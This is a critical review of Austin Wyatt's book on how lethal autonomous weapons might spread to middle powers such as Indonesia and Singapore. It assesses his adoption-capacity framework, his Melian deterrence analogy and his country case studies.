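# Austin Wyatt's book The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion

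## The book, its author and the theories it uses

*The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (2022) is a monograph by the political scientist Austin Wyatt on what happens when weapons that choose their own targets reach states other than the great powers. Wyatt argues that these weapons will spread quickly to middle powers (states with regional influence but without a great power's resources) because they are easier to acquire than earlier major weapons. He also argues that their spread will give Southeast Asian states such as Indonesia and Singapore more freedom of action between the United States and China, but make the region less stable.

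Routledge published the book in its series Emerging Technologies, Ethics and International Affairs, in hardback on 5 November 2021 (with a 2022 copyright date) and in paperback in 2023. The book grew out of Wyatt's doctoral thesis at the Australian Catholic University, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, for which he received his PhD in 2020. He traces the project to advice from David Hyunchul Shim, at whose robotics centre in South Korea he interned in 2016.

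When the book appeared, Wyatt was a research associate at UNSW Canberra, a campus of the University of New South Wales. In UNSW's announcement of the book, he extended its argument to Australia, which has long relied on better technology to make up for a small military and would lose some of that advantage if autonomous weapons spread. In 2022 he joined RAND Australia, part of the American policy research organisation. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, his work there has included research to help the Australian Defence Force deal with emerging technologies.

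### The gap Wyatt set out to fill

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Most of the debate and scholarship concerned whether the laws of war allow a machine to decide to kill, and how the great powers would use such machines. Wyatt objected that this left out the smaller states that might acquire the weapons soon after the great powers.

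Southeast Asia is his main example. Only three of the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) took part in the UN expert meeting of August 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that lobbies for a ban, had opened its Southeast Asian arm only the month before. As of September 2019, no ASEAN government had published its own position on a ban. The closest equivalent was a short statement from the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members include Indonesia and Singapore.

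The attendance figure is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because neither Indonesia nor Singapore had joined the CCW, as Wyatt notes later in the thesis, so both would normally have been absent from its meetings. Better evidence is that both governments were adding remote-operated and increasingly autonomous systems to their military plans while the diplomacy went on largely without them.

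To illustrate the gap in scholarship, Wyatt borrows an example from Michael Horowitz, the American political scientist whose work he relies on most. In a 2019 article, Horowitz imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous weapons present and argued that they could have raised the risk of escalation and weakened the American effort to deter Soviet ships from running the blockade. Wyatt considers Cuba's role instead, suggesting that its government might have interfered in the standoff with uncrewed craft or started its own escalation with weapons that were hard to trace.

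### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Wyatt defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a weapon platform that can analyse its surroundings independently and decide whether to fire "without human supervision or guidance". The wording comes from a 2018 article he wrote with Jai Galliott. The definition depends on who controls the weapon's "critical functions", the steps by which it selects, acquires, tracks and attacks a target. A LAWS controls those steps itself, whereas a person controls them from a distance in a remote-operated weapon such as the American Predator drone.

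Both the thesis and the book open with the Super Aegis II, a South Korean sentry gun in the Korean Demilitarised Zone. It carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, a kind of weapon that armies have used for decades. It can also distinguish between uniforms, and it gives a warning before it fires. Wyatt was struck that the system could select, identify and engage a human target with effectively no operator. But elsewhere in the thesis he writes that no publicly known weapon has yet crossed the line from "highly automated" to "autonomous", which would put the Super Aegis II just short of autonomous.

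Wyatt can tolerate the inconsistency because he treats autonomy as a scale and includes the cheaper, partly autonomous and copied systems lower on that scale. He even assumes that armies will keep a human supervisor over ground-based weapons, which would put those weapons outside his own definition. Many of his claims concern "increasingly autonomous" weapons in general, so a reader has to check each time whether the evidence is about LAWS or about simpler systems.

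Governments also disagree about the definition of LAWS, and Wyatt thinks states can use the disagreement to their advantage. In a 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense defined them as weapons that, once active, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British defence ministry's definition was stricter, requiring a system able to understand "higher level intent and direction". China, which endorsed a ban on the use of LAWS in April 2018, listed five conditions, including that nobody can switch the weapon off once it is running, that it kills regardless of the circumstances, and that it learns in ways its makers did not expect. Wyatt doubts that any state would want to field such a weapon, so a ban drafted on those terms would not cover most of the weapons now in development. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a February 2024 paper from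 the London defence think tank RUSI, still lists the lack of an agreed definition as an obstacle to regulation.

### Who adopts a new weapon, and when

Diffusion is the spread of a military technology, and of the ways of using it, from its first users to others. To predict how LAWS will diffuse, Wyatt starts from adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz presented in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In Wyatt's account of the theory, whether a state adopts an innovation depends on money and organisation. The innovation's "financial intensity" covers everything a state must mobilise to adopt it, not just the price of each weapon. It falls when civilian industry is already paying to develop the same technology. The organisational factor is a military's capacity to change how it works, which Horowitz judges by how the military defines its critical task, how much it invests in experiments,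 and how old it is.

Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft require so many resources that small states rarely acquire them early. Nuclear weapons also require specialised knowledge and face strong cultural aversion. Cyber weapons spread fast because they require far fewer resources and far less specialised knowledge, and face far less cultural aversion.

Critics of the theory have complained that it neglects international norms and domestic politics. Wyatt accepts the complaint and adds elements of an organisational theory by Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who also consider whether a society is receptive to the technology. He ends up with five variables to examine in each country:

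- the threats it faces;
- its resources, including its arms industry and its access to foreign suppliers;
- its military's organisational capacity;
- the attitude of its public;
- its military's ability to invent or copy the methods that make the weapon useful.

In the theory Wyatt uses, an invention becomes a major military innovation, one that changes how states use force, only when a military also develops the doctrine and organisation to exploit it. The demonstration point is the moment when a state first shows or uses the complete innovation and other states must respond. Britain was the first to deploy the modern tank, in the First World War, but Wyatt places the demonstration point of armoured warfare in 1939, after Germany had combined tanks with aircraft, radios and logistics. For armed drones he suggests 7 October 2001, the date of the first lethal missile strike from a Predator.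 The United States had already flown Predators over Kosovo, but only for surveillance.

Once an innovation reaches its demonstration point, other states can adopt it, develop a counter to it, form an alliance against the state that has it, side with that state, or reassert their neutrality. Wyatt expects officers to choose partly by analogy with the most similar thing they have used before, so he studies remote-operated drones as the forerunner of LAWS. LAWS had not reached a demonstration point when he wrote. Lieutenant Colonel Joshua Goldfarb of the US Air Force, who reviewed the book for Air University Press and corresponded with Wyatt in March 2025, thought that point was very near.

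### Rivalry among neighbours and among great powers

Wyatt uses theories of international conflict to examine the consequences of diffusion. In a security dilemma, one state arms to make itself safer, which makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. This can happen even if no state intends to attack. Wyatt argues that in earlier contests between great powers, small states could ease the dilemma by aligning themselves with a major power that protected them. A small state that uses new weapons to stay independent loses some of that protection and gives its neighbours reason to worry about its weapons.

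The "Thucydides trap" is the American political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger that a rising power and a ruling power will go to war, as Athens and Sparta did in Thucydides' history. Allison applied the idea to China and the United States in *Destined for War* (2017). Wyatt combines it with older theories in which a challenger, unhappy with the existing order, acquires the means to contest it. A major military innovation can supply those means, and Wyatt compares such an innovation to a circuit breaker that interrupts the leading state's conventional superiority.

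Wyatt adds small states to the analysis. The "Modern Melians" of his subtitle recall the islanders of Melos, whom Athens ordered to submit during its war with Sparta. He observes that scholars had borrowed the idea of the Thucydides trap without asking how autonomous weapons might change the position of small states caught in it.

Wyatt works within neo-realism, the school that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, but he is inconsistent about which branch he uses. In the literature review he reads the theories of great-power conflict from an "offensive" standpoint, which holds that states seek as much power as they can get. In the closing pages he calls his approach "defensive", which means that states want enough power to be secure. The difference matters because a Singapore that wanted only security might stop arming once it had enough, which would weaken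 the forecast of a regional arms build-up.

### Method and limits

Wyatt examines Indonesia and Singapore through qualitative case studies. He applies the same five variables to each country and traces how its government responded to earlier uncrewed weapons. He relies on public evidence from defence white papers, budgets, speeches, military journals, and the work of scholars and research institutes. Official figures on military spending were harder to find for Singapore than for Indonesia, and Wyatt filled the gaps from outside sources. He leaves surveys of the public and interviews with officers in the region to later researchers.

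Most studies of military diffusion examine innovations whose course is already known. Wyatt is forecasting, so he can't use a first user's spending and reorganisation as a benchmark. He uses the spread of remote-operated vehicles as a partial substitute, and limits himself to the technology and published operating concepts of mid-2019. In his review for Air University Press, Goldfarb considers the book's greatest limitation to be that it is a snapshot of a very fast-moving field.

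The book's assumptions deserve more attention than its cut-off date. Wyatt assumes that LAWS are a major military innovation, though he concedes that other scholars may disagree. He also assumes that LAWS will not face effective controls like those on nuclear weapons, that states will export complete systems to their friends, and that developing countries will be able to mass-produce or copy them. He supports this by analogy with drones and with cyber weapons, which smaller states and non-state groups have stolen or replicated. The analogies are reasonable, but his claim that the barriers to adoption are low depends heavily on these assumptions. The case studies can show only whether Indonesia and Singapore could absorb LAWS if the weapons were cheap and available, which the book assumes.

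Another assumption in Wyatt's thesis has aged poorly. He expected developers to concentrate on reusable platforms because he thought autonomy added little value to a munition that destroys itself. By 2025, however, he was drawing Goldfarb's attention to loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

Non-state armed groups also fall largely outside the thesis. Wyatt gives their presence as one reason for choosing Southeast Asia, but leaves a proper study of them for later, citing limited space and resources. Routledge nevertheless warns, in its description of the book, of "dangerous diffusion" to "smaller states and terrorist groups". None of the chapter titles refers to such groups. The warning about terrorists is best taken as a plausible extension of Wyatt's argument, since his case studies cover two governments.

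### From thesis to book

The book is much shorter than the thesis. Its references begin on page 208, while the text of the thesis runs to 359 pages. In the introduction Wyatt keeps his research questions, his hypothesis and much of his wording, but he replaces "Revolution in Military Affairs", the term he used throughout the thesis, with "major military innovation" and similar phrases. There has been a long debate over which inventions deserve the older term (the stirrup is one disputed case), and he had already declined to join it in the thesis. With the new term, the rest of his argument still depends on the assumption that autonomous weapons change how states fight.

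Wyatt only partly updated the introduction. The comparison with the early days of the Super Aegis II now extends to 2021, but the statement that no ASEAN member had taken its own position on a ban still covers only the period up to September 2019.

The thesis chapter on regional rules is chapter 9 of the book, and Wyatt and Galliott published a proposal on the same subject in a volume from Oxford University Press. Chapter 8 of the thesis has no obvious counterpart in the book. In it, Wyatt assessed which of the five possible responses to a demonstration point were likely to succeed for Indonesia and Singapore. Routledge's contents list places the chapter on regional power and stability directly after the one on Singapore's adoption capacity. Wyatt may have cut the material or moved it into those two chapters, and their titles fit either possibility. The thesis is therefore the safer source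 for his advice to each country.

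## Why Wyatt expects autonomous weapons to strengthen small and middle powers

Wyatt's core hypothesis is that LAWS have uniquely low barriers to adoption, so they will reach Southeast Asia's middle powers while China and the United States are still competing to master them. His argument that this would strengthen the middle powers has four steps:

1. The most important parts of an autonomous weapon are software and sensors, which spread easily and which civilian industry is already developing.
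2. Middle powers can therefore acquire useful versions soon after the demonstration point, without a great power's budget.
3. Even a limited arsenal would let a middle power threaten real harm to a great power that tried to coerce it.
4. A state that can make such a threat depends less on a protector, so it can more easily stay neutral or bargain with both sides.

Wyatt's claim that such rapid diffusion to lesser powers "has never occurred before" is too strong, going by his own examples. He opens a later chapter with a passage from the historian Ian Morris about small, marginal peoples who took up the chariot around 1700 BC and defeated richer states. He also treats cyber weapons as a recent case of fast diffusion. These precedents support his argument better than the claim of novelty does, since they suggest that cheap innovations have favoured outsiders before.

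### The four phases

Wyatt divides the life of a disruptive innovation into four phases, which he calls foreshock, innovation, response and impact.

In the foreshock, a simpler precursor (here the remote-operated drone) appears, becomes ordinary and spreads. Within two years of the first Predator strike, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah was flying Iranian-supplied drones for surveillance, and more than 80 states eventually acquired drones of some kind. Wyatt predicts that LAWS will follow a similar path, though more slowly. But he uses the figure of 80 loosely, first for states with any remote-operated aircraft and a few pages later for states able to deploy armed ones. He reports that Myanmar was the only ASEAN member with armed drones. The precedent therefore supports the spread of surveillance aircraft much better than the spread of weapons.

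The innovation phase covers both the invention and the doctrine that makes it useful. In 2019, Wyatt placed LAWS at the start of this phase. He thought a state could already build a weapon with full control over its critical functions, but would have to accept a high rate of lethal error if it used the weapon on a complex battlefield. He reported wide agreement that limited use in ground combat would become possible within two decades. Doctrine was only beginning to form, with proposals such as "centaur" warfare, which pairs human soldiers with machines.

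Wyatt departs from earlier accounts of diffusion in his view of the response phase, which begins at the demonstration point. Only a few states had the money to answer the battleship by building their own, but Wyatt expects small states to be able to adopt LAWS. However, he builds this expectation into his definition of a disruptive innovation, which is one whose barriers are too low to limit the number of early adopters. Showing that LAWS meet this definition therefore requires evidence about the technology, not just the framework.

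In the last phase, impact, the region becomes unstable, the weapon's many users refine it further, and a new balance of power may emerge. After earlier contests between great powers, the winner consolidated its lead and the region settled down. Wyatt doubts this would happen with LAWS, because neither China nor the United States could keep a large enough technological lead. He predicts a contest with several centres of power, in which regional states can stay neutral more easily.

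### Why the barriers might be low

Autonomous weapons need little new hardware. Armed drones, for example, carry the same Hellfire missiles as crewed Apache helicopters. The new element is software, which costs little to transmit and, in Wyatt's view, takes comparatively little specialist knowledge to use. Following Horowitz, he compares artificial intelligence to the combustion engine because a military can add it to many kinds of equipment, a little at a time. A middle power would not have to buy a new kind of force all at once, as it would with aircraft carriers.

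North Korea is Wyatt's best example. Sanctions can hinder its long-range missile programme, because missiles need special components and high-grade fuel that other governments can try to block. Its drone programme is harder to stop, because North Korean hackers could steal navigation software from any of hundreds of civilian companies, many with no defence contracts, and engineers could adapt it for an armed drone. Wyatt sees very little that other states could do to prevent this.

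Civilian industry also pays for much of the development. Software that lets a drone search a damaged building for earthquake survivors could help another drone search a building for enemy soldiers. Wyatt notes that the Mavic Pro, a small drone from the Chinese company DJI, could fly with less human control than early models of the American Reaper and cost roughly one five-thousandth as much. The Israeli military bought several hundred Mavic Pros for its infantry companies. Wyatt accepts that the Mavic can't replace a Reaper in other respects, but a small army may not need a Reaper.

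Uncrewed aircraft are also cheaper because they can do without some of the stealth and protection that a pilot needs. Wyatt contrasts them with the F-35 fighter, which accounted for 27.5% of the Australian Defence Force's capital spending in 2018–19.

Finally, a follower avoids many of the first developer's costs. It can wait to see which ideas work, then use sensors, software and methods that someone else paid to develop. The French navy was first with several major innovations in the late nineteenth century, including the submarine, yet Britain remained the leading naval power. (Britain was hardly a poor follower, so the example is better evidence for the value of waiting than for the prospects of small states.)

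Wyatt hypothesises that the resource demands of lethal autonomous weapons systems are low for followers and medium to high for first developers. He also hypothesises that the organisational demands are low for a follower that copies parts of another military's methods and medium for one that devises its own.

He adds two caveats. First, machine learning needs large amounts of data specific to the task. A torpedo that waits in a capsule for passing ships, for example, would need data on enemy vessels before the war began, and defence companies might not be able to get enough. Second, military systems must be much more durable than civilian ones and must withstand electronic warfare, such as signal jamming.

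The caveats weaken the North Korean example more than Wyatt allows. Stolen software from a self-driving car might help an armed vehicle navigate, but it would not enable the vehicle to recognise a particular warship or keep working under heavy jamming. RUSI's 2024 paper supports a narrower version of his claim. It describes the parts and expertise for a minimal autonomous weapon as widely available, even to non-state groups. Such weapons are often fragile, and one alone makes little difference to a modern military. Large numbers of them can cause trouble for Western forces, which often lack mass. The barriers to simple weapons therefore look low, but it remains unclear whether a small state could afford enough of them and support them in a war.

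### Melos and the poisonous shrimp

Thucydides tells the story of Melos in *The Peloponnesian War* (5.84–116). In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers, some of them from its allies, to the island. The Melians were colonists of Sparta who had tried to stay neutral in the war and refused to join the Athenian empire. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate with the island's leaders.

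The envoys refused to discuss justice, which they thought mattered only between equals. They told the Melians to submit and save themselves. The Melians offered to be neutral and friendly, but the envoys answered that Athens's subjects would see such a friendship as a sign of weakness. The Melians also hoped for help from the gods and from Sparta. The envoys thought the Spartans too cautious to cross a sea that Athens controlled.

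The Melians chose to fight. The Athenians walled in the city, and the Melians twice captured parts of the siege lines. After Athens sent reinforcements and someone inside betrayed the city, the Melians surrendered unconditionally. Thucydides records that the Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and later settled 500 colonists on the island.

In Wyatt's account, small states in the Melians' position could submit to one side or join a coalition, and joining usually meant putting the coalition leader's interests ahead of their own. Fighting alone was rarely realistic. He borrows Horowitz's example of Belgium in 1940, which would have lost to Germany even if it had responded perfectly.

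In a section headed "The Melian Offset", Wyatt argues that LAWS could give these states another choice. A middle power only has to make a great power's attack too risky and too damaging to the attacker to be worthwhile. It doesn't have to be able to win the war. It usually knows who its likely enemy is, so it can choose a few weapons with that enemy in mind. Wyatt connects this idea with the "poisonous shrimp", an image Singaporeans have used for a country that a bigger one could swallow but would regret swallowing. Great powers would then have to use incentives as well as threats with such states.

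His main example is a Singaporean threat to China's sea trade. Singapore's navy could not defeat China's, but Wyatt suggests that Singapore could use swarms of cheap, armed, uncrewed submarines, or autonomous mines that attack only Chinese naval vessels. He adds that Singapore could act less directly by delaying customs approval, launching cyber operations, refusing to protect Chinese-flagged ships from pirates, or giving the United States data on Chinese naval movements from a network of uncrewed sensors.

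The details make the threat less convincing. Mines that distinguish Chinese warships from all others would need the kind of data that Wyatt warns may be hard to get. Delaying customs approval and withholding protection require no autonomous weapons. Singapore also depends on the trade that passes through these waters, and China would know that carrying out the threat would hurt Singapore badly.

### Does the history support the analogy?

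In the thesis, Wyatt claims that the siege of Melos "eventually reached a stalemate" and that the Athenians "eventually sought terms". Thucydides describes the opposite. Wyatt attributes his version to Barkawi and Laffey's *The postcolonial moment in security studies* (2006), an article about the neglect of weaker peoples in that field. They stress how hard Melos was to conquer and call for a "Melian security studies" that takes the side of the weak. But they also write that Melos capitulated after a long siege, Athenian reinforcements and treachery, and they mention no Athenian request for terms, so the error is Wyatt's. In the book's introduction, he gives the conventional reading, in which the Melians lacked the means to play an independent role.

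The real ending of the siege of Melos better illustrates the problem Wyatt describes, because Athens destroyed a small neutral state that had no adequate deterrent. It is poor evidence for his solution, since the Melians made the siege harder for Athens, and Athens responded by sending more troops.

Athens's concern for its reputation weakens the analogy further. The envoys were weighing the losses from a siege against Athens's hold on its whole empire, which was worth far more than one island. A great power that reasons this way may accept heavy losses, and a failed first attack may give it more reason to try again. Wyatt himself argues that, in the contest between China and the United States, other states care more about the perceived balance of power than the objective one. Both great powers could therefore have a motive similar to Athens's.

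The threat to shipping in Wyatt's example of Chinese trade may also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Barkawi and Laffey note that Melian brigands were disrupting Athenian shipping and communications with allies. This modest ability to harass a great power at sea seems to have been one of the reasons Athens wanted to subdue Melos.

In *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, the ancient historian A. B. Bosworth draws a harsher lesson. He argues that the Melians were in no position to appeal to moral norms, and that a weaker party should accept the stronger one's demands and be glad that they are no worse. Someone who agrees with Bosworth could still accept Wyatt's advice to small states, provided that a small state has a deterrent, and the great power believes in it, before any demands arrive.

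An earlier Athenian expedition against Melos, in 426 BC, is a better precedent for Wyatt. Barkawi and Laffey, relying on the historian Donald Kagan, explain that the Athenians ravaged Melian farmland but did not try to take the city because its capture was not worth the strain on their resources. That strain protected Melos while Athens was fighting Sparta, but ten years later the two powers were formally at peace and Athens had forces to spare. The earlier expedition fits Wyatt's case fairly well, since he is concerned with small states during a contest between great powers, when each rival has other uses for its forces. Those states might lose this protection when the contest ends.

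A general argument about deterrence remains, and it does not depend on Melos. If a small state can credibly threaten losses greater than what an attacker stands to gain, including any gain in reputation, the attacker should leave it alone. LAWS would help if they made such a threat cheaper.

### Would great powers keep their lead?

The "levelling effect" is Wyatt's claim that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) narrow the military gap between small and large states. The obvious objection is that great powers will adopt the same weapons sooner and in larger numbers. Wyatt reports that the US Department of Defense put $9.6 billion into research and development of uncrewed technology in 2018, more than Indonesia's entire defence budget. Lower prices alone do not narrow the gap, because a drone that is cheap for Singapore is also cheap for China, which can buy more, replace its losses and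 pay for countermeasures.

Wyatt again answers that a small state needs to deter, not to win. A great power must project force in several regions and guard against its main rival, while a small state can concentrate on one opponent near home. This is a good answer, but it makes "levelling" a misleading name. Wyatt accepts that relative power will remain the foundation of international relations. His argument supports the narrower claim that a small state could become more able to hurt a large one, even if the large one remains far more powerful.

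Even that depends on how the weapons change the attacker's losses. A great power that sends machines instead of soldiers risks fewer lives, as Wyatt notes when discussing the danger of war between neighbours. The small state gains only if the extra damage it can threaten is greater than the losses the attacker avoids. This seems most likely when the attacker has to bring a few expensive ships close to shore, as in one of Wyatt's examples, where a swarm of autonomous boats disables an aircraft carrier's battle group in shallow water. It seems much less likely when the attacker can also send large numbers of cheap machines.

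A deterrent must also be visible. Wyatt, again following Horowitz, observes that states can hardly prove what an autonomous weapon can do without using it or revealing its code, which would make it easier to copy or hack. He raises this as a problem for great powers that want to impress each other. It may be worse for Singapore, which has less of a reputation to rely on and could not easily risk a demonstration that revealed its methods.

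Levelling would also affect Singapore's position among its neighbours. Its armed forces rely on better technology to make up for a small population and little territory. If LAWS are as easy to acquire as Wyatt believes, its larger neighbours can acquire them too, and he concedes that any lead Singapore gained would be temporary.

### The American security guarantee

Wyatt expects the spread of LAWS to make American protection less valuable. He considers that protection arguably the main reason for ASEAN states to support American over Chinese primacy. If Singapore could produce an adequate deterrent, or buy one cheaply from another early adopter, it would need the United States less. States that lost confidence in American protection could leave the American camp, declare neutrality or take escalatory steps of their own.

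He sees a weakness in the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan, launched in 2014, to preserve its military lead with technologies such as autonomy and artificial intelligence. The United States would pay to develop technology that spreads easily, and other countries could later match it for much less. Drones are a precedent, since the United States had an early lead but left much of the export market to China and Israel.

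Neither Indonesia nor Singapore has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so "guarantee" is a loose word for the protection they get from it. More importantly, Wyatt thinks limited adoption would work best for both countries as part of a wider diplomatic strategy. He also suggests that American help could overcome one of the main obstacles to using LAWS on a large scale, the need for sophisticated command and control. With LAWS, Singapore might bargain harder with Washington and would have more to offer Beijing in return for being left alone, but if it depended on the United States for command and control, it would still need American goodwill.

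## Whether Indonesia and Singapore can adopt these weapons

Wyatt's argument about deterrence depends on middle powers being able to adopt autonomous weapons and use them well. He is more cautious in his case studies of Indonesia and Singapore, the two largest military spenders in ASEAN, than in his general hypothesis. In the thesis, he concludes that Indonesia lacks the capacity to be an early adopter of LAWS. He thinks Singapore could manage "limited adoption", meaning it would adopt cheaper or partly autonomous systems that suit a middle power, without copying a great power's arsenal.

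### The five tests

Wyatt's five tests cover threats, resources, organisational capacity, public receptiveness, and the ability to develop or copy ways of fighting. Threats come first because they shape what a military wants to buy. Organisational capacity depends partly on age because, in Horowitz's theory, older organisations resist change more. Wyatt measures age by the time since a country lost a major war or changed regime, and by relations between its officers and civilian leaders.

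Public receptiveness is the hardest to assess, because Wyatt found no polling on autonomous weapons in either country. He relies on substitutes such as drone regulations, official statements and businesses' use of artificial intelligence.

Wyatt first applied the tests to remote-operated vehicles. Six ASEAN states could make or buy small and medium surveillance drones, but only Myanmar had bought armed ones, the Chinese CH-4. Myanmar is far from the richest member, so he inferred that a lack of money was not necessarily what held the others back. In his view, threats, military priorities and tensions with neighbours had mattered more than cost. This reading is sensible but awkward for his main hypothesis, because if cost did not stop these states from buying armed drones, low prices alone may not persuade them to buy autonomous weapons.

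The table gives the ratings Wyatt reached for LAWS.

| | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Financial capacity | Medium | Medium |
| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Foreign arms purchases | Medium | Medium |
| Critical task | Internal conflict and non-state groups; army dominates | Regional and internal security, deterrence, a technological lead |
| Investment in experiments | Low | High |
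| Organisational age | Little experience of war between states; weak civilian influence | Hierarchical; three major reorganisations |
| Public acceptance | Expected | Expected |
| Copying ways of fighting | Improving with equipment; little evidence with doctrine | Strong record, especially with American ideas |

Wyatt's rating for Indonesian public opinion contradicts his own case study. He cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 74% of Indonesians opposed American drone strikes, and concludes in his chapter on Indonesia that public support for autonomous weapons is unlikely. Two chapters later he expects acceptance, partly because Indonesians had not visibly opposed the state's use of drones for other purposes. Opposition to American strikes is weak evidence of how Indonesians would view their own country's weapons, so "unknown" would have been a better rating.

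### Indonesia: enough money, but an army that looks inward

Indonesia's defence budget was about $9 billion in 2017, not far below Singapore's $10.2 billion. Indonesia's budget was only 0.8% of its economy, and the armed forces did not always receive what the government had proposed. Wyatt reports that they had about $1.16 billion for research, development and procurement in 2018, roughly half of Singapore's figure. Much of the rest went on personnel and on maintaining old equipment from many suppliers.

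Four state-owned firms dominate Indonesia's arms industry, and the armed forces often prefer foreign equipment even when a local firm makes something similar. Indonesia buys from many suppliers because Britain and the United States have embargoed it in the past over human rights, and this gives it many possible sources of autonomous weapons. However, Indonesian law requires foreign sellers to transfer technology in large deals, and Wyatt expects the makers of autonomous weapons to face export rules that forbid this.

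Indonesia's larger obstacle is a disagreement over what its armed forces are for. Civilian leaders have wanted a modern force that can project power at sea. The army, which dominates the other services, worries more about rebellion and separatism, and it posts soldiers alongside every level of government, down to the village. If the country were invaded, the army plans to fight a guerrilla defence of the outer islands to buy time to defend Java. Retired generals hold senior positions in political parties, so civilian governments have struggled to impose their priorities.

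Wyatt therefore expects Indonesia to want modest systems. He thinks it would get more use from the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, than from Taranis, a British design for a long-range stealth drone. Long-endurance craft that monitor the sea for piracy and illegal fishing would also suit it. Such modest systems, however, would do little to deter a great power.

Horowitz's measure of organisational age does not work well for Indonesia and Singapore. Indonesia changed regime when Suharto fell in 1998, while one party has governed Singapore since independence. By that measure, Indonesia's military should be more open to change, but Wyatt finds that Singapore's is. For Southeast Asia, he instead relies on civil-military relations, which fit the evidence better.

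Indonesia has some experience of learning from equipment it buys. It ordered German armoured vehicles in the early 2010s, and about five years later the state firm Pindad was offering a medium tank designed with a Turkish company. In late 2018 the defence ministry's research agency and a small local firm showed a prototype sentry gun. Wyatt describes the gun as supervised, meaning that a person oversees it, so it does not meet his definition of a LAWS. The prototype is evidence that Indonesia can build a simple autonomous weapon, though its armed forces would still have much to learn about using one.

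### Singapore: able to adopt, but reluctant to arm

Singapore has stronger reasons than Indonesia to want autonomous systems. It is small, depends on sea trade, and has an ageing population and larger neighbours whose defence budgets could catch up with its own. Singapore already spent 3.2% of its GDP on defence in 2017, and Indonesia could overtake it by spending a much smaller share of its own.

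Singapore's state-owned ST Engineering builds ships, armoured vehicles and electronics, and upgrades foreign aircraft. The country's largest defence laboratory employs more than 1,500 scientists and engineers, and a separate agency coordinates research with procurement. Wyatt also credits the armed forces with a long record of adapting foreign ideas. They were first organised partly on the Israeli model, and later adapted American methods for linking units through shared information networks.

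Singapore's weakness is how it innovates. Senior officials choose the direction, agencies study each purchase at length, and the armed forces improve their equipment in small steps. Junior officers have little room to challenge the strategy. Singapore did set up a directorate to question established thinking. Wyatt puts its first-year funding at 1% of the defence budget in one chapter and at S$8.25 billion in another. The second figure is almost certainly wrong, since the whole defence budget was S$14.2 billion in 2017.

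This slow process suits a technology that a military can add gradually. It would be a handicap if autonomous weapons required a sudden change in how Singapore fights. Wyatt thinks Singapore can manage the gradual kind of change, and the systems he lists from 2018 and 2019 are consistent with that:

- The Protector, an Israeli-designed patrol boat that Singapore's navy had used since 2005, was remote-operated with limited autonomy.
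- The Stinger, a small drone with a light machine gun, was under development at ST Engineering. A soldier would pick the targets and the drone would then attack them, so it would be partly autonomous.
- The Multi-Role Combat Vessel, due by 2030, was a planned warship that would act as a mothership for uncrewed craft. Automation would reduce the crew, but the ship was not itself an autonomous weapon.

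None of these met Wyatt's definition of a LAWS. He expected Singapore to avoid armed autonomous systems that its neighbours might find threatening, unless provoked. Singapore had followed the same policy with larger drones, buying them for surveillance while keeping the ability to arm them quickly.

This restraint conflicts with the argument that LAWS would help Singapore deter China. The armed submarine swarms in Wyatt's example are the kind of weapon he predicts Singapore will avoid in peacetime. The ability to arm drones quickly might deter an enemy that knew about it and expected Singapore to have enough warning to arm them. It would be much less useful against a sudden attack.

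### What each state should do when the weapons arrive

Wyatt treats the five responses to a demonstration point (adopting, countering, balancing, siding with a great power and staying neutral) as options a state can combine.

Neither Indonesia nor Singapore can fully adopt these weapons. Wyatt recommends that Indonesia buy finished systems that work under human supervision. One possibility is a robotic pilot like South Korea's Pibot, which could extend the use of ageing aircraft. Singapore could go further because it can modify what it buys and has already planned for autonomous systems in its next reorganisation.

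His account of how the two states could counter these weapons is less convincing. He suggests that Indonesia could buy remote-operated drones such as the CH-4, add cheap civilian models and improve its cyber forces. Cyber attacks might disable an enemy's autonomous weapons, but Indonesia had no national cybersecurity policy when he wrote. He explains how the drones would help Indonesia patrol its territory, but not how they would counter a neighbour's autonomous weapons. Buying them looks more like a cheaper form of adoption. Singapore had a cyber command with 2,600 authorised posts, but relying on less advanced weapons would go against its long-standing wish to stay ahead of its neighbours.

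Wyatt rejects siding with a great power as an option for either country. China was Indonesia's largest trading partner, and Indonesia remembered the American embargo. Singapore bought most of its imported weapons from the United States but traded more with China than with any other country. Openly aligning with China would also alarm Malaysia and Indonesia, and Singapore has worked hard to avoid being seen as a Chinese outpost among Malay neighbours.

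The remaining options are neutrality and cooperation within ASEAN. Neutrality would give Indonesia time to modernise, and joint training and procurement could spread the costs. A Singapore-led agreement on sharing information about piracy has worked fairly well, but when Indonesia proposed an ASEAN peacekeeping force in 2004, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam blocked it. Joint patrols with uncrewed craft therefore seem more realistic than a military alliance against the first state to field LAWS.

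At the start of the chapter, Wyatt concludes that both countries should rely mainly on diplomacy, supported by limited adoption of the weapons. By the end, he recommends that Singapore rely mainly on adoption, supported by neutrality and regional cooperation. This later advice fits Singapore's higher ratings better. For Indonesia, he consistently argues that the weapons would somewhat strengthen a diplomatic strategy but would be a poor substitute for one.

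### The argument that few states can fight with drones

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute that such technology spreads easily. They argue that a state needs an advanced industry to design and build drones, and organisation and infrastructure to use them effectively. They conclude that fears about the spread of drone warfare are "significantly exaggerated", as are claims that globalisation redistributes military power.

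Gilli and Gilli add in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an extract from the article, that these constraints make drones unlikely to promote conflict between countries. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, a version for general readers published in The Diplomat in 2016, they reject the common description of drones as a "game-changer".

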